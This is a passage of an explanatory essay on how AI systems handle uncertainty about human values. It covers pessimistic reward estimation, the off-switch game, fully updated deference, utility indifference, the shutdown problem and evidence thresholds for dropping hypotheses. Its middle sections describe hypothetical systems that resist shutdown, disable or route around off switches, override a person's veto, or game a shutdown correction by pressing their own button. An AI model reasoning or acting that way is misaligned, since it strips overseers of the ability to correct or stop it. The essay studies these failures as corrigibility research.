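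Confidence intervals are another way to be pessimistic. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable different groups of human raters are, and rank each answer by the lower end of the confidence interval for its reward. This improved the chosen answers in 17 of 20 comparisons with methods that used the plain estimate, but by at most about 3%. The answers were scored by another reward model, not by people.

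*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds the worst case over an ensemble into the training of a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model.

An ensemble is useful only if its members make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent models an ensemble is really worth. For J equally noisy models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho), the answer is

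J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. Afrin and Shihab also prove that comparing the models' scores with each other cannot reveal an error that they all share. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would if long answers really were better. A pessimistic score therefore won't reduce this error.

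### When one extreme hypothesis decides everything

Suppose the robot adds a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion, under which both burning and boxing the paper score -1,000. The robot will now leave the attic alone if it uses either worst-case planning over all the hypotheses or minimax regret, because neither rule depends on how improbable the new hypothesis is. A broad enough hypothesis space contains a hypothesis like this for almost every useful action. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

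If the new hypothesis gives all three actions -1,000, including doing nothing, their worst cases tie and the rule can't be used to choose between them. Minimax regret works better here. A hypothesis under which every action is equally bad produces no regret, so the robot would go back to boxing the paper.

Averaging can be just as vulnerable if rewards have no limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing ten trillion lowers the average by 10,000, which is larger than any other reward in the attic example. One reply is to limit the rewards. Cohen and Hutter keep theirs between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis with 1% probability can change an average by at most 0.01. But a limit also makes real disasters count for less. If rewards in the attic example can't go below -10, burning the paper averages 9.02, which is higher than without the limit.

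A probability threshold is the more natural response for a learner that is already deciding which hypotheses to take seriously. Any threshold between one in a billion and 1% would remove the absurd hypothesis and keep the letters. But this works only if the posterior gives absurd hypotheses less probability than serious ones. If two hypotheses make the same predictions, their relative probability depends entirely on the prior.

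### Rewards on different scales

Comparing rewards across hypotheses assumes that a point means the same thing under each one. If every reward in the letters column were multiplied by 1.6, an owner who treasures the letters would still make the same choices, but boxing the paper would average 6.02 and burning it 5.92. The robot's decision would change because of a scaling factor that it couldn't have inferred from the owner's choices.

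The other rules have the same problem. Adding 300 to every reward in the letters column makes the worst case 8 for burning and 6 for boxing, so the worst-case planner burns the paper. This doesn't affect minimax regret, but dividing the letters column by 60 makes that rule switch to burning too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handled this problem in their lava world by giving every reward function a common reference point. When they set the reward of the starting square to zero under every hypothesis, the robot tended to stay put whenever it was very unsure. Setting the reward of the average training behaviour to zero worked best, probably because the new maps were so similar to the training maps. They expected the best reference point to depend on the situation.

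A reference point fixes the zero of each hypothesis's scale but not the size of its unit. A designer could rescale each hypothesis so that its best action scores 1 and its worst scores 0. This treats the hypotheses equally, but it makes losing the letters no worse than failing to clear some space, and the average for burning rises to 0.99, compared with 0.66 for boxing. For reward models, Afrin and Shihab recommend calibrating every model against a common target, because having each model rank the answers doesn't justify adding up their scores. The robot might use money as its common target, expressing each hypothesis as the amount the owner would pay to keep the letters or gain the space. This assumes that ten pounds matters equally under every hypothesis, which is a reasonable convention, but one the robot can't learn from the owner's choices.

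The imitator avoids the problem altogether. Its hypotheses give probabilities for actions, and probabilities are already on a common scale.

### A parliament of hypotheses

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a different approach, which he had been developing with Toby Ord for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They imagined a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and trade votes across many decisions. The action with the most votes always wins, but the delegates behave as though an action's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so even a theory with few delegates has something to trade.

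In the attic example, 60 delegates represent the hypothesis that the owner badly wants space, 39 represent the milder version, and one represents the letters hypothesis. If this is the only decision, burning the paper wins by 99 votes to 1. But if the delegates will also vote on hundreds of other chores, the letters delegate could give up its vote on 50 of them in exchange for 50 votes to box the paper, which would give boxing a majority. The other delegates should accept if each of those chores matters more to them than the few points they lose by boxing the paper.

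Unlike averaging and the worst case, the parliament doesn't need a common scale, because no delegate has to compare its points with another's. It also limits extreme hypotheses, because a hypothesis with a one-in-a-billion probability has almost no votes to trade, however large the values it assigns. But the letters are safe only if there are enough other decisions to trade votes on, and a disaster may come before they arise. The proposal also doesn't specify how delegates should bargain, and different procedures could produce different deals. For an irreversible action, a designer might prefer to let a small minority of delegates force the robot to ask.

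### When doing nothing does harm

Doing nothing is often not a neutral fallback, although the attic table gives it a reward of zero under every hypothesis. If the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil when its hypotheses start to disagree, stopping in the middle of the kitchen could be the most dangerous thing it can do. A planner that sets the current state to zero under every hypothesis would not account for this danger, because it treats staying put as safe by definition.

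The robot should therefore score doing nothing under every hypothesis, like any other action. Under a hypothesis where the oil is about to spill on a child, standing still might score -200, which would count against it when the robot compares worst cases. The designer can also choose a different fallback for each situation, such as putting the pan down on the nearest clear surface.

The pessimistic agent hands control to its mentor when every plan looks worthless, which is better than freezing if the mentor answers in time. The robot in the attic has plenty of time. Asking first is worth up to about 2 points, by the same calculation as for the tray routes. If the owner is away for the week, the robot can box the paper and ask later, since it can still burn the paper then.

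## Does keeping values uncertain make a system accept correction?

The robot in the attic asks before it burns the paper because it is unsure what its owner wants. But owners also need to be able to stop a robot that hasn't asked. A system with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues argue that a system uncertain about people's values lacks this reason, because a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that its plan is bad. If they are right, keeping value hypotheses open would make a system's mistakes both rarer and easier to correct.

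### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this argument as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be negative. It can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

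In Russell's example, a robot assistant must decide whether to book its owner into an expensive hotel. Neth (2025) works through the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The robot thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from -40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, the owner approves 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because the owner turns down the other 40% of bookings, which would have been worth -20 on average.

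In general, the gain from waiting is the smaller of two numbers:

probability that U is negative × average loss when it is,

probability that U is positive × average gain when it is.

The first is the advantage of waiting over acting at once, and the second is its advantage over switching off. Neither can be negative, so with a fully informed person the robot never does worse by waiting. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, it does strictly better by waiting.

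The gain from asking can be tiny, though. Neth also considers a robot that thinks the booking is worth between -10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the advantage of asking falls from 8 points to half a point. A robot that lost one point by waiting for an answer would book without asking.

### What the game assumes

| Premise | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
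| The robot's goal is to benefit the person | It may have reasons of its own to stay on |
| The robot thinks U could be positive or negative | Waiting gains it nothing |
| The person knows whether U is positive and chooses accordingly | The person may stop good actions and allow bad ones |
| The robot treats the person's choice as evidence about U | Being switched off is no different from a power cut |
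| Waiting costs nothing | A confident robot acts at once |
| The robot can't learn about U in any other way | It can disable the switch, learn, and then decide for itself |

The comparison to a power cut comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If lightning stopped the robot 40% of the time, regardless of what the hotel was worth, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot would do better to book at once. Uncertainty about U makes no difference, because lightning carries no information about U.

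Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also let the person make mistakes. They picture a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of being overruled.

Responsiveness is how much the person's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, for each extra point of U. Being overruled means the person rejects what the robot would have chosen on its own. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive only in proportion to responsiveness, so when responsiveness is zero, uncertainty does not make waiting any more attractive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to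 any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified and found that it waited more readily but was less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Keeping hypotheses by discounting good evidence therefore makes the robot less useful, even when it also makes the robot easier to stop.

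### Learning first and deferring later

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have a reason to disable its off switch. Yudkowsky considers this a fundamental flaw, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why.

A system starts with three hypotheses about human values and acts on the first. When its programmers move towards the shutdown button, it concludes that the first hypothesis is wrong, which leaves the other two equally likely. Under one, the best possible world is full of paperclips, and under the other it is full of staples. The system could fill half the world with each, or it could shut down and let people pursue what they value. According to Arbital, the half-and-half world would probably score better on average than anything people would plausibly do, so the system doesn't shut down.

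A wider range of hypotheses helps at first. In the table below, 100 is the best possible score under whichever hypothesis is true. The scores of 5 for people and 95 for learning first are made up.

| Option | Two hypotheses left | A hundred hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the world equally among them | 50 | 1 |
| Shut down and let people decide | 5 | 5 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is true, then pursue it | 95 | 95 |

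With a hundred incompatible hypotheses, the last option beats shutting down, which in turn beats dividing the world equally. Comparing only shutdown and equal division seems to support late elimination, but once the system has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

Making the hypotheses impossible to tell apart, to prevent this, would also remove the system's reason to defer. It had that reason only because it expected people to behave differently depending on which hypothesis was true, and if they do, it can learn from watching them. If no observation can distinguish the remaining hypotheses, a system that maximizes expected value acts on their average, just as it would act on a single fixed goal. A worst-case planner doesn't average, but once its set of hypotheses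 stops changing, it also ranks outcomes in a fixed way and may rank being shut down low.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a system that is certain people want paperclips but unsure of the colour. It asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that defines its target as people's internal satisfaction. This system has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but also a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. Both systems are uncertain and ask sensible questions, but neither can learn what matters most, because all of its hypotheses share the same mistake.

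### If the system really does know better

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, replied that such examples assume the failure by giving people's real values zero probability. Suppose the real values are among the hypotheses, and the system refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than people under every one of them. If it is right, shutting it down would be bad by people's own standards. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, and more capable systems should have fewer of those. Vendrov concluded that fully updated deference combines two other problems, a prior that leaves out the truth and competitive pressure to build systems that act effectively instead of ones with accurate beliefs.

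Paul Christiano responded that designers still need a learning method that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers think this is very difficult, and they want corrigibility because it might let people fix a system whose values came out wrong. Fully updated deference is a good argument that uncertainty about values can't provide that kind of corrigibility. Christiano added that uncertainty could still be useful if systems are far from having learned all they can.

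Astral Codex Ten published a similar exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell argued that a system could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had excluded everything better. He added that even staying switched on to observe could use scarce resources or block a railway line, so an uncertain system would ask permission for that too. And if acting on the system's final hypothesis gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, he argued, they would probably still do far better than without the system.

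Yudkowsky answered that the system will stop investigating once more evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain, and will then act on the average of the hypotheses that remain. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently write. People would never need to correct a system with a perfect rule, but if its designer left out one line, the system wouldn't let anyone add it.

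According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether a system can end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. A learner that deletes hypotheses clearly can, because deleting the true one has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero. Eliminating hypotheses late makes this less likely, which supports Russell's side, but it can't restore a hypothesis that was missing from the start.

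### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a system that stays uncertain, keeps the right hypothesis and still ignores its off switch. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) The person's values depend on a number θ (theta), which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth

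2 − 52θ,

which is 2 if θ is 0 and -50 if θ is 1. The person has the value of θ and can recommend an action.

There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The faulty system then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1. It takes the risky action whatever the person recommends and however uncertain it is about θ. The error and θ = 1 occur together with a probability of 5%, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

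Adding an off switch that the system may choose to obey doesn't help. The faulty system calculates that shutting down would lose at least 2 points, so it continues. If the programmers hard-code it to shut down on command, the person can recommend the safe action and then press the switch if the system disobeys. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if a route avoids the place where the switch works, the faulty system takes it, and the average is negative again.

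No rule for eliminating hypotheses would have prevented this, because the error changed what each value of θ meant, and the system never eliminated either one. Carey also shows how such errors can pass a safety check in which the system follows orders for a while and starts acting on its own only if its model predicts those orders well. If the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, its predictions can be perfect. The system could then take the bad action every time, even if the good one was shutting down.

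### Answers that might mislead

Neth accepts that the robot is trying to benefit its owner, but rejects three other assumptions behind the result.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot maximizes expected value. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. Agents that work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may refuse it too. The general proof that information is worth having doesn't apply to these agents, but they may still defer. In the booking example, a planner that considered only the worst case would still ask an informed owner, because the worst result of asking is 0 and the worst result of booking is -40.

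The proof also requires the robot to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Real systems can only approximate Bayesian updating. A robot that recognizes this may reasonably expect to misuse some of what it learns, and it can then be rational for the robot to avoid that information.

Neth's third target is the assumption that the owner's answer reveals what they want. The owner might be lying or mistaken, or the robot might mishear. Suppose the answer is misleading with probability e, and take the robot that thinks the booking is worth between -10 and 90. Asking is now worth

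0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

Booking at once is worth 40, so the robot stops deferring when e exceeds about 1.2%. The less confident robot, with a range from -40 to 60, would keep deferring until about 31% of answers were misleading. As a robot becomes more confident, smaller doubts about its owner are enough to make it stop deferring.

The confident robot can still value the owner's answer as information. At an error rate of 2%, listening and then choosing freely is worth 40, while obeying the answer is worth slightly less. The robot would book regardless of the owner's answer, so it could listen to the answer and then ignore it.

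Neth accepts the objection that a robot with a reasonable prior shouldn't always obey a person who makes mistakes. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people from a badly chosen goal. If that protection depends on a well-chosen prior, designers have replaced one hard specification problem with another. In Neth's example of what could go wrong, a confident system carries out a plan to stop climate change without asking anyone, and the plan permanently turns the sky orange.

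### A 1% chance of disaster

A made-up example, not taken from these papers, can test whether refusing to rule out hypotheses restores deference. An action is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01. Acting at once has an expected value of 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. Deferring to a person who knows which case is real has an expected value of 9.9, because the person stops the action only when it would be worth −500.

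Suppose the person always vetoes the bad action but also vetoes the good one with probability v. Deferring is worth 9.9 × (1 − v), so acting is better once v exceeds about 51%. If the person's vetoes don't depend on which case is real, deferring is worth (1 − v) × 4.9, and acting is better for any v above zero. The robot has the same hypotheses and the same uncertainty in both versions.

More generally, let q be the probability of the bad case and c the chance that the person vetoes the bad action. Deferring is better when

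q × 500 × c > (1 − q) × 10 × v.

With q at 1%, the person has to veto the bad action about twice as often as the good one. The next table shows how this requirement changes as the robot becomes more confident, for a person who always vetoes the bad action.

| Probability of the bad case | Value of acting | Value of deferring, no wrong vetoes | Wrong vetoes the robot tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 | 9.9 | up to 51% |
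| 0.1% | 9.49 | 9.99 | up to 5% |
| 0.01% | 9.949 | 9.999 | up to 0.5% |
| 0.001% | 9.9949 | 9.9999 | up to 0.05% |
| Eliminated | 10 | 10 | none |

Keeping the disaster hypothesis makes a difference, because a robot that has eliminated it gains nothing by deferring. If that robot expects the person to wrongly veto even one good action in a million, it prefers to act. But keeping the hypothesis at a very low probability has almost the same effect as eliminating it. Suppose its probability is 0.001% and the person wrongly vetoes 1% of good actions. A veto then raises the probability of disaster to only about 0.1%. Acting is still worth 9.49, against 0 for stopping, so the robot would override the veto if it could.

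A worst-case planner would defer in every row except the last, because it ignores how improbable the disaster is. Combining late elimination with pessimism gives the strongest deference in the example. It can also lead the planner to resist correction, because the planner must account for any surviving hypothesis under which being switched off is the disaster. A robot carrying hot oil might resist its owner for that reason.

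Ambiguous behaviour by the person can also keep a system uncertain, which makes correction harder. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that when an action is best under both the true goal and a false one, seeing a person take it can leave the system uncertain, even if the person chooses perfectly. For example, suppose a robot gives the true goal a probability of 10%. The person takes an action that is the single best one under the true goal but ties with one other for best under the false goal. The robot then raises its probability for the true goal to only 18%.

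### Accepting shutdown for other reasons

Other researchers have looked for systems that accept correction whatever they believe about values. Soares and colleagues define a corrigible system as one that at least tolerates being altered or shut down, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes sure that any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

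They began with a system that pursues a normal goal until someone presses a button and then gets a reward for shutting down. If the reward is too low, the system has a reason to prevent the press, and if it is too high, it has a reason to cause one. A technique called utility indifference adds a correction to the shutdown reward:

expected normal value if nobody presses − expected shutdown value if somebody does.

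The system then expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. Unfortunately, it also won't give up anything to keep the button useful. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even slight inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

The system can also exploit the correction. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the system could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the correction gives the system the same amount after tails. The system therefore builds the arm and shuts itself down whenever the coin lands tails.

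In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that suggest why this is so hard. Under apparently harmless conditions, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. A useful agent will usually have one of these preferences. For example, suppose an agent can discover anything from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can lack a preference between the two in at most six. The last theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more now to control the button later.

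The second of these results assumes that the agent can compare every pair of options, and Thornley suggests dropping that assumption. People sometimes have no preference between two very different jobs, and still have none after a small pay rise in one, though the rise would decide the matter if they were exactly indifferent. An agent could lack a preference between short and long runs in the same way, while still caring about doing well in the time it has.

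In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid worlds, where stepping on a button made the game last longer. Training rewarded them for choosing at random between shorter and longer games and for collecting as many coins as possible in each. They learned to do both almost perfectly. Grid worlds are much simpler than a household, but the approach doesn't require the designer to list the right values. However, such an agent has no built-in reason to treat a shutdown as evidence that its goal was wrong, so people would still have to find the mistake themselves.

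A developer can also write a code of conduct that requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. A rule like this doesn't become weaker as the model grows more confident about what people want, but it works only if training makes the model follow it. Soares and colleagues warn that if designers merely add penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, a system with a conflicting goal has a reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover.

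Carey recommends a shutdown module that would override the rest of the system on command and is small and simple enough for programmers to verify. The system should have no reason to damage or avoid the module and a slight reason to keep it, even if the system's prior or reward function is wrong. A household robot with such a module could still ask about the attic because it is unsure what its owner wants. If the robot was sure and didn't ask, the owner could use the module to stop it.

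## How much evidence elimination should require

A shutdown module limits the damage from a robot with the wrong values, but its designer still has to decide how much evidence should make it drop a hypothesis. One way to decide is to compare two costs, and drop a hypothesis when

its probability × the loss from wrongly dropping it < the cost of keeping it.

This rule is a way to frame the problem, not a published result about value learning, though it uses ideas from the statistical theory of sequential testing.

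Suppose wrongly dropping a hypothesis would cost a million times as much as keeping it. The robot should then keep it until its probability falls below one in a million. If the hypothesis starts at even odds against a single rival, and the owner's answers are independent with error rate e, the number of net contradictions n has to satisfy

((1 − e) / e)^n > 999,999.

The table gives the smallest n for this case and for three other levels of stakes.

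| Loss ÷ cost of keeping | 10% errors | 30% errors | 45% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 9 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 17 | 69 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10 | 25 | 104 |

Each net contradiction divides the odds by the same factor, so the number required grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. Nobody can say exactly what a box of family letters is worth, but at a 10% error rate, a designer who misjudges the loss by a factor of a thousand gets the requirement wrong by only about three net contradictions.

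The error rate matters much more. Write it as 1/2 − ε, so that ε measures how far the answers are from chance. When ε is small, each net contradiction shifts the logarithm of the odds by about 4ε, and each answer adds only 2ε net contradictions on average. The average number of answers is therefore about

ln(loss ÷ cost of keeping) / (8ε²),

and halving ε quadruples it. For stakes of a million, the robot needs about nine answers at a 10% error rate, 43 at 30% and 690 at 45%. At 49.5%, it needs about 69,000.

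### Stopping at a fixed lead

Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s, collects observations until the evidence for one hypothesis over another reaches a fixed level. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives a new proof that the test is optimal for a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. In this case, the test stops when heads lead tails, or tails lead heads, by a fixed number. Any rule that makes fewer errors needs more tosses on average. For the robot, each toss corresponds to an answer, and the lead corresponds to the net number of contradictions.

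A robot can ask far fewer questions if it stops once one answer leads the other by a set number. At a 10% error rate, a robot that fixes the number of questions in advance needs 23 to bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a million. A robot that stops at a lead of seven has an even lower chance of error and needs about nine questions on average.

Pabbaraju and colleagues score each rule by its Bayes risk, the expected loss from errors plus the expected loss from making observations. If an error is as bad as asking a million questions, the leads with the lowest Bayes risk are 7, 15 and 49 for the three error rates, compared with 7, 17 and 69 in the table. The table's figures are too high for unreliable answers if the designer counts only the next question against keeping a hypothesis. One more answer from someone who is wrong 45% of the time will hardly ever change the decision,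 so keeping the hypothesis means asking many more questions, and the designer should count them all. Stopping at a lead of 69 instead of 49 raises the Bayes risk from the equivalent of about 544 questions to 691.

In *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) extend the problem to many hypotheses and let the learner choose its questions. One of their rules stops when the leading hypothesis reaches a probability of 1 − 1/L, where L is the loss from a wrong choice, measured in questions. This applies the loss-based threshold to the combined probability of all the rivals. For a learner that fixes its mix of questions in advance, they prove that the expected number of questions plus the expected loss from a wrong choice grows with log L, and that no other stopping rule does much better when L is large.

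Treating the rivals together matters because one question can test many of them. If each question tests a thousand hypotheses, keeping any one of them takes a thousandth as much effort. The ratio of loss to effort then rises from a million to a billion, and the requirement at a 10% error rate rises from seven to ten.

### Seven answers with one cause

All these figures assume that the owner's mistakes are independent. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that a test with two thresholds is generally not optimal without this assumption. In value learning, the bigger danger is that the robot counts one mistake many times.

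Suppose there is a 1% chance that the owner can't see the vase from the armchair and therefore always picks the faster route. The owner then picks the faster route seven times in a row. If the answers were independent with a 10% error rate, the odds against "the owner cares about the vase" would be 4.8 million to 1. But because of the possible blind spot, this run has a probability of about 1% if the owner cares and about 48% if the owner doesn't, so the odds are only 48 to 1. The odds peak at about 67 to 1 after three answers and then fall, because an owner who sees the vase and doesn't care about it becomes more likely to have picked the slower route by mistake. The robot would learn more by asking once from beside the vase, or by asking someone else in the family.

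Tiredness can also affect many answers at once. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over seven batches, agreement between them fell from 92 to 60, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two of the students gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests that they were labelling without paying much attention.

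Tiredness was probably not the only cause. Agreement was 98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 65 for those they labelled more than a day apart, and the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines. Some tweets were also ambiguous, so disagreement didn't always mean that somebody was wrong. But a robot that treats the error rate as fixed can become too confident that a hypothesis is false. If its owner's error rate rises from 10% to 30%, then after seven net contradictions the robot will calculate the hypothesis's probability as one in 4.8 million, when it should be about one in 380.

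### What keeping a hypothesis costs

The most visible drawback of requiring more evidence is the time people spend answering. For *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how they wanted an assistive robot to behave in a kitchen. Covering every combination of settings would have taken 153 pairwise comparisons. The researchers stopped each session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, and by then participants had completed only about 41 each, or one every 44 seconds. At that pace, ruling out one hypothesis at stakes of a million takes about six minutes if 10% of answers are wrong, half an hour if 30% are, and more than eight hours if 45% are.

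The same participants answered other kinds of question much more quickly, taking about four minutes to fill in a questionnaire and about six to give spoken or written feedback on the whole task. A sentence like "that scared me, it's too fast" also carries more than one bit of information, although the robot then depends on a language model to interpret it correctly.

Better comparisons help too. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that jointly chooses questions and the environments in which to ask them. Participants gave it a median workload score of 1.83, compared with 2.67 and 2.33 for two alternatives. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), twelve people reported a lower workload when explanations accompanied the preference queries. The queries were also far less physically demanding than guiding a robot's arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7), though the arm-guiding figures came from an earlier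 study.

*To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024) describes a feeding robot that includes the burden of asking in its decisions. It weighs how well it will do the task against the workload that a question is likely to cause. This is close to a working estimate of that burden, but it is rough because the workload scores used to train the robot were noisy and its predictions for the time between questions were not always intuitive.

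Keeping hypotheses also takes computation, mainly to search a huge space for the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial explanations instead of complete theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. They leave open how to derive risk bounds from partial explanations.

Forgone benefits can be a larger loss than either, as they were for the most cautious guardrail in the exploding-bandit experiment. Unlike asking a question, forgoing a benefit doesn't give the robot any information.

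Finally, a developer may have competitors who won't wait. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a competitor's less careful system will cause the same loss anyway. Waiting then prevents only a tenth of the expected loss, which lowers the requirement at a 10% error rate from seven net contradictions to six. If the delay also made the loss from keeping the hypothesis a hundred times as large, the requirement would fall to four. Competition is therefore a weak reason to skip questions when people answer reliably, but the temptation grows as their answers become less reliable. At a 45% error rate, the two changes together lower the requirement from 69 to 35, which saves about 340 answers.

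### Ways to bring a hypothesis back

A robot that can restore a hypothesis loses less by wrongly dropping it.

The simplest method is to store discarded hypotheses and test them again later. This takes little storage, at least at the scale of the batch-cutting experiments, where saving all 16 of the learner's networks in each of 150 rounds would have taken little more than a gigabyte. But the robot also has to store the answers or collect new ones, and a stored hypothesis can't prevent a bad decision between tests.

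Another method is to keep every hypothesis above a minimum probability. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied a learner that combines the predictions of several experts when the best expert can change. Treat each value hypothesis as an expert. After every answer, their fixed-share method updates the probabilities as usual and then moves a small share, s, of each hypothesis's probability to the others. With n hypotheses,

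new probability = (1 − s) × own probability + s / (n − 1) × total probability of the others.

With two hypotheses, neither one's probability can fall below s. Bousquet shows that the formula follows from Bayes' rule if the best expert changes with probability s at every step. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) points out that setting s to zero gives ordinary Bayesian updating. An ordinary posterior over fixed values therefore assumes that the owner's values never change, which a robot has little reason to be certain of.

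### When the owner changes

Suppose the owner puts speed first and has answered 200 questions with a 10% error rate. About 180 answers contradict the care-first hypothesis and 20 support it, a net of 160 against. Then the owner inherits their grandmother's china and starts to put care first.

| What the robot does with care-first | New answers before it leads | What the robot gives up |
|---|---|---|
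| Deletes it | It never leads | Any chance to follow the change |
| Keeps an ordinary posterior | About 200 | Speed, because old answers count in full |
| Stores it and tests it on the last 20 answers | About 11 | Evidence from older answers |
| Keeps it at 0.1% or more | About 5 | Confidence above 99.9% |
| Keeps it at one in ten million or more | About 10 | A little speed |

The last two rows show how to choose the minimum. With a minimum of 0.1%, the hypothesis can never fall below a threshold of one in a million, so the robot can never ignore it in a high-stakes decision. With a minimum of one in ten million, the robot can ignore it, and eight net answers are still enough to bring it back. Because the number of answers needed grows logarithmically, making the minimum ten thousand times lower adds only about five answers.

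Herbster and Warmuth prove a limit on what such changes cost. If the best of n experts changes k times, and no single prediction can lose more than 1, their algorithm's extra loss is of order

k log n + k log(L / k),

where L is here the loss of the best possible sequence of experts. Each change costs about as much as searching through the n experts again, plus something for not knowing when it happened. The limit doesn't depend on how long learning continues. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) gives a different limit for fixed share, which grows with the square root of the number of rounds. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, allowing for ten changes instead of one roughly triples it.

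People also return to old preferences. An owner may want speed on school mornings and quiet whenever the baby sleeps. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, study the case where the best expert keeps switching within a small group. Their method mixes past posteriors into the current one, so a hypothesis that did well before can recover faster. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, contrast this with mixing in a little of the original prior, which they compare to a weak restart. Mixing in past posteriors suits an owner whose preferences recur, while a weak restart should work better for one who develops an entirely new value.

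None of these methods can distinguish between a person whose values have changed and a different person answering. If a visiting child answers the robot's questions for an afternoon, the robot may adopt the child's values.

### A threshold for each action

A robot can use different thresholds for the same hypothesis because the loss from ignoring it depends on what the robot is about to do. Ignoring the letters hypothesis might risk 20 times the loss from taking it into account if the robot moves the paper to the garage, and a million times that loss if it burns the paper. At a 10% error rate, the robot could ignore the hypothesis after two net contradictions when it moves the paper, but only after seven when it burns it. After four, it could move the paper to the garage and decide later whether to burn it.

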